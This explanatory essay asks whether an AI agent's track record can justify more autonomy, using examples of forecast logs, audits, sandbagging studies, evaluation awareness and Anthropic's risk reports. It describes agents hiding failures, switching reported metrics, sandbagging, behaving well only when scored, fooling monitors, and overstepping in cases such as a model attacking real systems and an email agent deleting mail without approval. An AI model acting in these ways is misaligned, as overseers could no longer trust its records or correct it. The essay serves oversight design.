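The fourth incident was not in the original 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed it. The wider search could also miss incidents, because any without the signs that the first scan looked for would never have reached the second. A reviewer can also misjudge what it reads. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and this persuaded the monitor too.

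### What trial registration changed

Drug companies were once almost completely free to choose which trials to publish. But to sell a drug in the United States, they had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials, so researchers could later compare the published record with the full one. Turner and colleagues did this in 2008 for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. According to the summary of their findings in *Reporting bias in medical research*, companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were unpublished, and 11 of the other 14 were published as positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

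From 2005, leading medical journals required researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. By their count, the share of negative trials that companies published accurately had risen from 11% to 47%.

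The paper's list of trials suggests that registration helped negative results reach print. Of the 15 negative trials of the newer drugs, all eight with a registry number were published, compared with one of the seven without. However, five of the six unpublished trials concerned a single drug, so one company's decisions may explain much of this difference. Turner and colleagues also note that lawsuits and publicity could have improved reporting without the new rules.

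Registration did not ensure that companies reported the result they had planned to. Two of the eight registered negative trials appeared only in a combined paper, where a different method of handling patients who dropped out made the combined result statistically significant. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials and found ten negative ones that were published as positive because the papers omitted unfavourable outcomes or switched the main outcome.

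The server agent could do the same. It might forecast that 95% of order pages will load in under half a second, miss that target, and then report instead that the average page loaded faster. The overseer can prevent this by using only the query saved with the forecast to settle it.

Reporting rules also need someone to enforce them. Turner and colleagues cite more than $5 billion in accrued but uncollected government fines under the 2007 law. The FDA's own records were much more complete because companies needed its approval to sell their drugs. An overseer has similar leverage over an agent and its vendor because it can refuse to consider giving the agent more autonomy until every registered forecast has a result.

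### Making omissions visible

A time stamp proves that a forecast came before the result, but not that it was the only forecast. The server agent could register a 10% and a 90% chance of success for the same change, then present whichever scored better. The log therefore has to reveal missing entries as well as altered ones.

Khan and Kumar K S make deletions and changes detectable by including in each log entry a hash of the one before. If someone deletes or alters an entry, the later hashes no longer match. They built such a log from the 45 sessions in their study. It took up a fifth as much space as the original transcripts, and a check detected an entry they had deliberately altered. An outside party should regularly save a copy of the latest hash, so that nobody can rebuild the whole chain unnoticed.

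An outside party could also keep the full log, but it could preserve only what it was sent, and raw logs can be dangerous to share. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. Their log leaves out the content of messages, commands and files, which protects the secrets but makes it harder for an outsider to check whether an entry is true.

The company could catch unlogged actions by having its servers reject any change without a task number and requiring a result for every number it issues. Suppose it issues 100 numbers and the log shows 80 successes and 5 failures, with 15 results missing. Ignoring the missing results gives a success rate of 94%, while counting them as failures gives 80%, the lowest the true rate could be.

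Forecasts need a different rule. If a missing result counted as an ordinary failure, the agent could forecast a 0% chance of success, abandon the task and receive a perfect Brier score. The overseer could give every missing result a score of 1, the worst possible, whatever the forecast was. The agent then never improves its score by hiding a result, and it still scores best by honestly forecasting its chance of success given that a result arrives. The overseer should exempt results that are missing because of a monitoring failure, if someone other than the agent has confirmed the failure. It should also count separately the tasks that the agent openly stopped before changing anything, because a penalty for stopping could push the agent to make a change it has come to doubt.

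Random audits can then test whether the log is accurate. If an auditor checks 5% of changes, each hidden failure has a 95% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all n hidden failures is about 0.95ⁿ, or 8% for 50 failures.

| Hidden failures | All escape if 5% of changes are checked | If 10% are checked | If 25% are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 6% |
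| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |

Audits are therefore good at exposing a habit of hiding failures, but they are likely to miss a single disaster. To find serious harm, the company should check whether the agent had changed anything before each outage or lost order.

The table's figures also depend on the auditor recognising every failure. An auditor who recognises half of them effectively checks 2.5% of changes and would miss all 50 hidden failures 28% of the time. If auditors did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the chance of missing all 50 would be 71%.

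Software could check every report instead of a sample. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's claims with its recorded actions. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 percentage points better than the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. But the detector reads only the agent's recorded actions, so it can't find a change that is missing from the record. The auditor should first check that every change in the servers' own history has an entry in the log, then draw the sample from that history.

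## What if an agent behaves differently when it knows it is being scored?

A complete and accurate log can show how the agent behaved while it was being scored. But the overseer has to decide how much freedom to give the agent afterwards, and the agent may behave differently then if it can tell when it is being scored.

An agent that knows it is being scored might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The overseer would then underestimate what it can do. An agent might also behave better than it otherwise would. For example, the server agent could stay within its authority on changes it expects someone to inspect and take shortcuts on the rest, so the overseer would think its conduct is better than it is. Both behaviours are easier for a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when someone is testing it.

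Offering autonomy as a reward gives an agent less reason to sandbag, because a poor record delays promotion, and more reason to behave well while it is being scored. An agent that can tell when it is being scored can misbehave even before promotion, by being careful on scored changes and reckless on unscored ones.

### When underperforming still pays

Sandbagging can help an agent keep its freedom if strong ability brings tighter restrictions. Suppose the company requires approval for every action by an agent that can find security holes in its servers. The server agent would keep more autonomy by deliberately failing the security test. AI developers similarly use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which models need stronger safeguards. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models underperformed when prompts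 indicated that high ability would result in shutdown or the removal of knowledge.

Poor early performance can also make later progress look better. Weber and Taneja's rule requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent that needed correction on 4% of its changes throughout would never qualify, but one that made extra mistakes at first and then brought its rate down to 4% could.

Skill scores have the same weakness if the baseline comes from the agent's own early work. Suppose the server agent can succeed on 90% of changes but deliberately succeeds on only 70% in its first month, and the overseer uses that 70% as the baseline. The agent then works normally and forecasts 90% every time. Its Brier score is 0.09 and the baseline forecast scores 0.13, so its skill score is 31%, even though its forecasts don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. After an honest first month, its skill score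 would have been zero. The overseer can avoid this by setting the baseline from changes that people or other agents made.

### How well can evaluators detect sandbagging?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the other three only harmless oddities. To confirm the hidden ability, the researchers required each sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password. The other team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

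The team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, fewer than the average of two and a half from tossing a coin for each model. Detection had mostly worked in an easier practice round, though the team had missed one of the two sandbagging models there too.

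Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less to an overseer who mainly wants to know how capable the agent is. Demonstrations from other tests did not work, so a company would need examples that closely match the server agent's own tasks.

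Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models across both rounds and one team of detectors are too few to estimate how often detection works. They also trained underperformance directly into the models, which may make it easier to remove than sandbagging that a model adopts for its own reasons. But a model that reasons about whether to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas the directly trained models could underperform without such reasoning.

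Some researchers look for signs of sandbagging in a model's answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that clinical psychologists use on people who may be faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and has about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the small language models in the study were told to underperform, they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) studies this kind of position preference as another possible sign of sandbagging, and warns that a sophisticated model could make its answer pattern look normal.

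The psychologists' test would be easy to apply to a prediction log. If the server agent consistently forecast a higher chance of success for changes that failed than for changes that worked, it would probably know which were which. The test could catch only crude sandbagging, since an agent that made its forecasts slightly vaguer would look like an ordinary mediocre forecaster.

An overseer could also test whether an agent would sandbag if it had a reason to. *Propensities Please* (2026) asks a model the same data-analysis questions with and without a note describing them as a test for dangerous abilities. The note includes a warning that models scoring too high will undergo a procedure that significantly reduces their capabilities. For the server agent, the overseer could draw the questions from past faults and write in the note that agents with high scores will lose access to the database.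 If the agent scored lower with the note, that would suggest that it is willing to sandbag, even if it has not done so in its log.

### Can models tell a test from real work?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation, using the questions that worked best for that model. The models' AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance), with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored the same company's older ones, so later models are probably better still.

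A model that often confuses tests with real work could still pass hundreds of tests and have many opportunities to misbehave, if it misbehaved only on the tasks that looked most real. Suppose its impressions of how real a task looks follow bell curves with the same spread for tests and for real work, and it misbehaves only on the tenth of its real tasks that look most real. With an AUROC of 0.89, about one test in 800 would look that real. With an AUROC of 0.76, about one in 90 would.

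These measurements are approximate. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may never do so unprompted while working. A model could also underreport its ability to recognise tests, and nobody has checked whether this happens. Models may also be partly recognising the writing style of another AI system. The identity of the model in a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the answers, when it should have explained none.

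There is some evidence that models act differently when they are aware of being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed how models acted in safety tests by altering the internal signals associated with this awareness. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is a developer's published account of its tests on a model), which reported that the model's rate of mentioning being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A low rate would not have shown that the model was unaware, because models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1% of the time but don't obviously behave as if unaware of being tested.

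An agent that knows it is being tested may also behave worse, because it may think its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real work.

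It is also unclear how much the models believe such statements. When the researchers edited the record of the original incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When asked about the incident afterwards, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's testing before release had not shown a risk of misconduct this serious.

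### Why a clean record may prove little

Bayes' rule shows how much a good record should change an overseer's mind. Suppose the overseer starts with a probability u that the agent is untrustworthy. A trustworthy agent always produces a clean record, meaning one without any misconduct, and an untrustworthy agent produces one with probability c. After seeing a clean record, the overseer should put the probability that the agent is untrustworthy at

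uc / (uc + 1 − u).

If c is 1, this simplifies to u, and the overseer has learned nothing from the record. The table assumes a starting probability of 10% and an overseer who sees 1,000 clean changes.

| What an untrustworthy agent would do | Chance of 1,000 clean changes | Probability that the agent is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehave in 1% of changes, whether or not anyone is scoring them | 0.004% | About 1 in 200,000 |
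| Behave well when it recognises scoring, but fail to recognise it and misbehave in 1 of 1,000 scored changes | 37% | 3.9% |
| Always recognise scoring and behave well | 100% | 10% |

The log looks the same in all three cases. The conclusions an overseer can draw from it depend on how well the overseer assumes an untrustworthy agent could recognise scoring, and the overseer can't use the log to check that assumption.

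A longer record doesn't solve this. If the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that an untrustworthy agent would always recognise scoring, c can't fall below 0.2. The probability that the agent is untrustworthy then stays above 2%, even after a million clean changes. The rule of three would put the rate of misconduct below 3 in a million, but only for changes made under the same conditions as those in the log.

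### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains the fullest real argument of this kind. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable internal system. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One risk Anthropic assesses is that such models might misuse their access to an organisation's systems in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. They might, for example, alter the results of safety research. Anthropic calls this risk low.

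The possibility most relevant to a track record is what the report calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment. This would be a serious tendency to act against people's intentions, across many kinds of task, that nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely, and part of its case is an argument from earlier models:

1. People have used and studied earlier Claude models extensively without finding misalignment of this kind.
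2. They would probably have found it, because the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misconduct.
3. Anthropic trained the new models in similar ways.
4. The new models are therefore unlikely to have it either.

Anthropic also uses evidence from experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of the training itself, and direct tests of the new models' behaviour. It judges that each of the four lines of argument alone makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely".

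The combination is only as strong as the claim that models can't hide serious misbehaviour. Suppose a severely misaligned model that can't hide would pass each of two checks one time in five. If the checks are independent, it would pass both one time in 25. But if there is also a 10% chance that the model can hide from both, its chance of passing rises to

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 13.6%, or about one in seven.

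More checks of the same kind could never bring this below 10%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's argument has the same structure, because experience with earlier models and direct tests count as evidence only if misconduct would have shown up in them. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may be better at hiding than it believes, that they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

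Some direct evidence supports the claim about hiding. In June, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to hide such an attempt. That conclusion depends on models writing out their plans where a monitor can read them, and on the monitor judging them correctly. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation misjudged what it read.

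The history of this argument is also a reason for caution. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) already relied on experience with earlier models, and the company called the risk very low at the time. In April, after assessing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described it as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the rating to low in August, and SiliconANGLE reports that it did so because of the cybersecurity incidents. One of those incidents happened in January, before the February report, but nobody found it until August, so the record had looked better than it was, apparently without any model trying to hide anything.

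### What METR concluded

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's outside assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

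METR (2026) had raised a related concern in its review of an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It said its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during the process.

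METR's reason for agreeing matters for anyone extending autonomy. If a model is safe because it couldn't do much harm, its clean record is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Similarly, if the server agent has behaved well mainly because it could change only timeouts, its record is weak evidence about what it would do with more access. Promoting the agent would remove that limit without adding to the evidence.

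### Scoring ordinary work

A clean record is more informative when an untrustworthy agent would find it harder to produce. The most direct way to make it harder is to score the agent's ordinary work, so that it has no separate test to recognise. A prediction log suits this because it covers every real change. The overseer should keep scoring after a promotion, since an agent that behaves well only while logged is much less dangerous if the logging never stops. However, it could still do harm that the monitoring doesn't measure.

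For random audits, the overseer should draw the sample only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't know which changes will be in it.

The drawback of ordinary work is that it seldom tempts the agent to do anything seriously wrong. The server agent might make thousands of changes without ever having a chance to give itself permanent access to the payment system. Mythos 5 went wrong in a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic had never tested its models in that situation. It has since added such a test, and expects that other gaps remain.

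Evaluators can create rare situations without making them obvious by building tests from real work. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the model's last reply and having another model write a new one. When Li and colleagues tried this, traces of the original model remained even after they had replaced nine messages. They recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the model being tested. The company could build tests from the server agent's own past tasks and run them on a copy of the database. It could also ask another copy of the model to distinguish these tests from real tasks, and give less weight to clean results on tests that the second copy easily identifies.

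The overseer could also directly measure how much scoring affects the agent's conduct by announcing an inspection before a random half of the changes, then inspecting all of them equally closely. If the agent exceeded its authority in 1% of the announced changes and 3% of the others, the overseer would need about 770 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 changes a day, that would take about a month. The test could expose a habit of taking shortcuts, but it would probably miss an agent that was waiting for one valuable opportunity.

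## Does a record on low-stakes tasks carry over to high-stakes ones?

An agent that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is scoring it can still do worse when its work changes. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the tasks in an agent's record and its new tasks. Promotion causes this shift by design, because the company promotes the server agent to do things it couldn't do alone before.

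A record is also harder to build on high-stakes tasks. They are rarer, and the server agent might adjust timeouts every hour but move the order database to new hardware only once a year. Mistakes are harder to reverse, and few agents can have much of a record on irreversible actions, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Results may also take longer to appear. For example, a company may not learn that its backups are unusable until the day it needs one. Attackers also have more reason to interfere, because they gain more from tricking an agent into sharing payment details than into changing a timeout.

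### Reweighting the record

If the overseer knows how the new work will differ from the old, there is a standard correction. Sort the changes into types. If type k makes up a share qₖ of the new work, and the agent failed on a fraction fₖ of its logged changes of that type, its estimated failure rate on the new work is

Σ qₖfₖ.

The overseer gets the same answer by weighting each logged change of type k by qₖ/pₖ, where pₖ is that type's share of the record. The same weights work for Brier scores.

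Suppose the server agent has made 10,000 changes without a failure, and 20 of them were high-stakes. By the rule of three, its overall failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But the 20 high-stakes changes show only that its failure rate on such changes is below about 14%, and the other 9,980 add little evidence about that rate. If half of the agent's work after promotion is high-stakes, each of those 20 changes gets 250 times its original weight, and the agent could still fail on about 7% of its new work.

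If the record contains no changes of some type, pₖ is zero, so the weight is undefined and the record sets no limit on the failure rate for that type. An overseer who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would still expect the agent to fail half the time. That is probably too pessimistic for an agent that does similar work well, but the case for a lower figure depends on the overseer's judgment of how similar the work is.

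Waiting for more cases may not be practical. At 50 changes a day, the server agent makes a high-stakes change about once every ten days. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would require 300 high-stakes changes without a failure, which would take more than eight years.

A good calibration score can hide the same problem. Suppose the agent gives every change a 99% chance of working. That estimate is accurate for the ordinary changes, but only 70% of the high-stakes ones work. The success rate over all 10,000 changes is 98.9%, so the agent looks almost perfectly calibrated.

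Reweighting also assumes that the agent will fail on each type of change as often as before, and that the mix of work doesn't depend on the agent's weaknesses. The second assumption is false when attackers choose the requests. If the agent mishandles only one type of request, and that type makes up 0.1% of ordinary use, it ordinarily fails 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who discovers that type can send nothing else. For work that attracts attackers, the overseer should care more about the agent's failure rate on its worst type of request than about its average failure rate.

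### An email agent that lost its instructions

An important type of task can be missing from a record without anyone noticing. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted about what happened with an email agent built on OpenClaw, software for running agents on a personal computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox before Yue gave it access to her real one. In the post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved.

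The agent started deleting mail anyway. Yue messaged it several times from her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was using. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier part. The instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process. This may not be the full explanation, because Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed something.

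If compaction was the cause, more weeks with the test inbox would not have revealed the fault, because that inbox was too small to trigger it. An agent with a prediction log could have forecast every day that it would delete nothing without approval, and received a perfect score. Reweighting wouldn't have helped either, because Yue would have needed to treat inboxes large enough to trigger compaction as a separate type of task, and she would have known to do that only if she already knew about the danger.

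### Does calibration survive a change of task?

Zhang and colleagues measured this directly by training their calibrator on one set of questions, using it on another, and comparing the results with those of a calibrator trained on the second set. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

| Trained on | Used on | Calibration error | Calibration error if trained there | AUROC | AUROC if trained there |
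|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

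The calibrator transferred well between some question sets and very badly between others, and it would have been hard to predict which. It failed to transfer between MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, although the two looked fairly similar on the features it uses. It did transfer between MMLU-Pro and StrategyQA, even though StrategyQA tests a different kind of knowledge, perhaps because both require short answers.

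On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibrator trained on other tasks separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the one trained on the exam itself. Its probabilities were wrong, but a statistical correction could fix them. That correction requires results from the new tasks, and the server agent has only 20 results for high-stakes changes.

A correction learned on the old tasks could even make confidence estimates less reliable on new ones. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the model's raw probabilities on different mathematics problems. An overseer who has learned to read the server agent's 90% as 70% on timeout changes might be wrong to do the same for database migrations.

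Training an agent to give honest probabilities doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compared a new method of training models to state their confidence with older ones. After training on programming, one older method matched the new one's calibration on programming problems. But when models trained on programming were tested on mathematics, or the reverse, the new method was better calibrated. *CALIBER* (2026) also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, but describes the problem as still challenging.

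Varied experience seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues trained their calibrator on seven sets of questions and used it on GAIA, its calibration error was 0.118. Calibrators trained on just one set other than GAIA had errors of about 0.26. Even one trained on GAIA itself had an error of 0.142, although it separated successes from failures slightly better. This is another reason to prefer a varied record to a longer one.

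Agents are also less reliable on longer tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, who previously worked at OpenAI, told Goldman that an agent with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over 20. If the steps are independent and all must be correct, the agent completes only 36% of such tasks. A good record on single changes may therefore be weak evidence that an agent can complete a migration that requires dozens of them.

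Forecasts made partway through a long task can also be nearly useless. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on five open-weight models answer difficult research questions, using up to 80 tool calls, and state their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and every other signal tested scored 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

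Li and colleagues propose that this happens because agents keep abandoning one approach for another. On a benchmark of hard web searches, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence predicted the final result poorly before the last switch and much better afterwards. The researchers recommend waiting for the final forecast and starting again if it is low. That works for a web search, but the server agent can't restart a migration after deleting the old database. A company would do better to divide such a migration into stages, each with its own forecast and a way to undo it.

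### When the agent itself changes

The agent can change while its tasks stay the same. Its vendor may release a new model, an engineer may rewrite its prompt, its memory may fill with notes from earlier work, or the company may give it a new tool. Changes that look minor can matter. In the Confidence Game, rewording the prompt changed how often the model bluffed.

An update that makes an agent more successful can make its forecasts worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that software can check raised accuracy, but worsened calibration and Brier scores on unfamiliar tasks compared with the original model. Switching vendors carries a similar risk. Barkan and colleagues found that most OpenAI models became slightly better at telling successes from failures as they worked through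 multi-step coding tasks, while Claude models became worse.

Updates can also make an overseer's monitoring signals unreliable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the untrained model's certainty about its choice of words predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three simulated environments. After training, the model was most certain of its words on steps that led to failure in two of the environments, so the signal's AUROC fell to 0.40 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A company that had built a monitor on this signal would have inspected the wrong changes after the update.

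Suppose the agent made 10,000 changes without a failure before an update. The overseer then has to decide what to do with the old record.

| Treatment of the old record | Highest failure rate still plausible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in full | 0.03% | The update may have introduced a fault |
| Count each old change as a tenth of a new one | 0.3% | The fraction is a guess |
| Start again from zero | No limit | Frequent updates could prevent the agent from ever qualifying |

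Discounting doesn't fit the way updates usually go wrong. An update will probably leave most of the agent's behaviour unchanged but occasionally break something badly. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent still fails once in 10,000 changes, and a 10% chance that the update introduced a fault that spoils 5% of them. After 47 clean changes, about one day's work, the probability of the fault falls to 1%. If the fault would spoil only one change in 1,000, reaching 1% takes about 2,700 clean changes, or nearly two months' work.

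This suggests keeping the old record but restoring human approval for a trial period after each update. The trial should last long enough to reveal the smallest fault that the company couldn't tolerate. For most work, that would be much shorter than the time needed to build a new record. When the agent gets a new tool, it should start from zero on the actions that only that tool makes possible, because the old record doesn't cover them.

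The company can also test the new version on the old log. It would show the agent each past change as it looked beforehand, hide the result, and ask for a forecast. It could score thousands of forecasts in an afternoon, but the test would be valid only if the agent had not seen the results in its training or memory. The test would also not show how the agent behaves when it has to choose or carry out a change, since it would only be making predictions.

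### The dispute over deferring to AI

AI safety researchers disagree about a much larger version of this problem. AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and at some point people may have to decide whether to defer to them. Deferring would mean letting AI systems do nearly all of this work, and make many of the important decisions about it, without effective human review. A record of ordinary tasks would not include anything comparable to that.

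Some researchers think that tests could justify deferring to AI agents. The agents would have to be at least as capable and trustworthy as the people they would replace, but not perfectly safe. They argue that good behaviour usually carries over to similar tasks. If it collapsed after a small change, the likely causes would be an outside attacker, someone who had corrupted the training data, or an agent that had only been pretending to behave well. If developers can rule these out, a small step beyond the tests should be safe. Agents could get far beyond the original tests in many small steps, testing themselves and one another before each. Supporters compare the agents' good behaviour to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a gentle nudge but might fall out after a hard one.

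Critics object that small errors may accumulate from step to step, and that the agents can correct only the errors they recognise. An agent can also fail at unfamiliar work without deceiving anyone, because it lacks a skill. Yue's agent seems to have changed its behaviour sharply without an attacker or deception. Moving from a small inbox to a huge one evidently looked like a small step to a specialist in AI alignment, although a supporter could reply that it was a large one. The features that Zhang and colleagues used also made Humanity's Last Exam look closer than it was. The argument therefore depends on a reliable way to measure the size of a step beforehand.

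*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2026) examines what the tests would have to show, mostly setting aside deliberate deception as a separate problem. Even with deception set aside, people would need evidence about tasks they could not have checked, "in a regime we can't afford to run even once". Some of the actions, such as building a more capable AI system, are too risky for developers to carry out just to observe the consequences.

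Greenblatt thinks the length of the work is a smaller obstacle than judging the result. If AI systems were going to work alone for five months, developers could run a one-month trial and extrapolate by only a factor of five. But for some kinds of research, people might need many months or even years to check what the systems produced in the trial.

Greenblatt suggests several partial solutions. Developers could test an AI system in a field that people understand well, such as string theory, after removing the known results from its training data. They could also train versions of a system with weaker supervision and on shorter tasks, then measure how much worse they behave on harder work. If supervision makes little difference, developers have more reason to expect good behaviour on tasks that nobody can supervise. Greenblatt expects such tests to help developers improve their systems but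 not to provide high assurance. If developers could not gain more time, Greenblatt would probably still favour deferring to AI systems, despite the huge risks.

Both sides accept that a good record isn't enough without a reason to expect the behaviour to continue. The strongest objection is that some situations can't be rehearsed, and no number of successes elsewhere can show what an agent would do in them. The problem is milder for the server agent, because people can eventually tell whether the company lost orders or data. But nobody can fully rehearse an attack by a skilled opponent who has studied this agent.

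A single action may also be enough to cause the damage. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) found that its evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that would require a model to act reliably and avoid detection for a long time, but less reassuring about harms from one-off actions. An unreliable agent would probably fail somewhere in a plan with 100 difficult steps, but deleting the server agent's only backup might take just one command.

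### Narrowing the gap

Raising the stakes gradually can narrow the gap. The company could let the server agent make changes that put at most $500 at risk, then double the limit each time the agent's record justified it, passing $50,000 after seven doublings. If a fault appeared only when more than a certain amount was at risk, the company would encounter it when the possible loss was at most twice the previous limit. Yue could similarly have tried the agent on part of the real inbox, then on twice as much, and might have discovered the compaction problem with fewer emails at risk.

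Raising the stakes in small steps doesn't remove the need for a much longer record on the highest-stakes tasks. It also won't expose an agent that is waiting for a larger opportunity to misbehave.

Simulation can supply cases that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. The company could let the agent restore a ruined database hundreds of times on a copy of its systems. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used simulated high-stakes situations to find failures in leading models acting as agents, including covert changes to code and help with fraud. Finding a failure in simulation is more informative than finding none, because the designers can include only the dangers they have thought of and the agent may recognise the simulation. Yue's test inbox, for example, was a simulation that lacked the feature that mattered in the real inbox.

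The company can check how realistic its copy is by running ordinary changes on it. If the agent fails on 2% of them both in the copy and on the real servers, and for the same reasons, its results on simulated disasters deserve more weight. The company should still log the simulated results separately.

Limits on damage make a dangerous task more like the ones already in the record. For example, the servers could keep deleted files for 30 days, or apply each change to 1% of customers first. Software should enforce these limits independently of the agent. Yue's rule about approval was in the conversation, where compaction could remove it. Compaction would not have removed a rule built into the email program that required confirmation before each deletion. Some harms can't be undone even with these limits, such as sending customers' data to a stranger, so a person should continue to approve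 actions of that kind.

### What shadow mode can settle

In shadow mode, where a person decides and acts, the agent can build a record on real high-stakes cases without being able to cause harm directly. But the company learns only what happened after the action the person chose.

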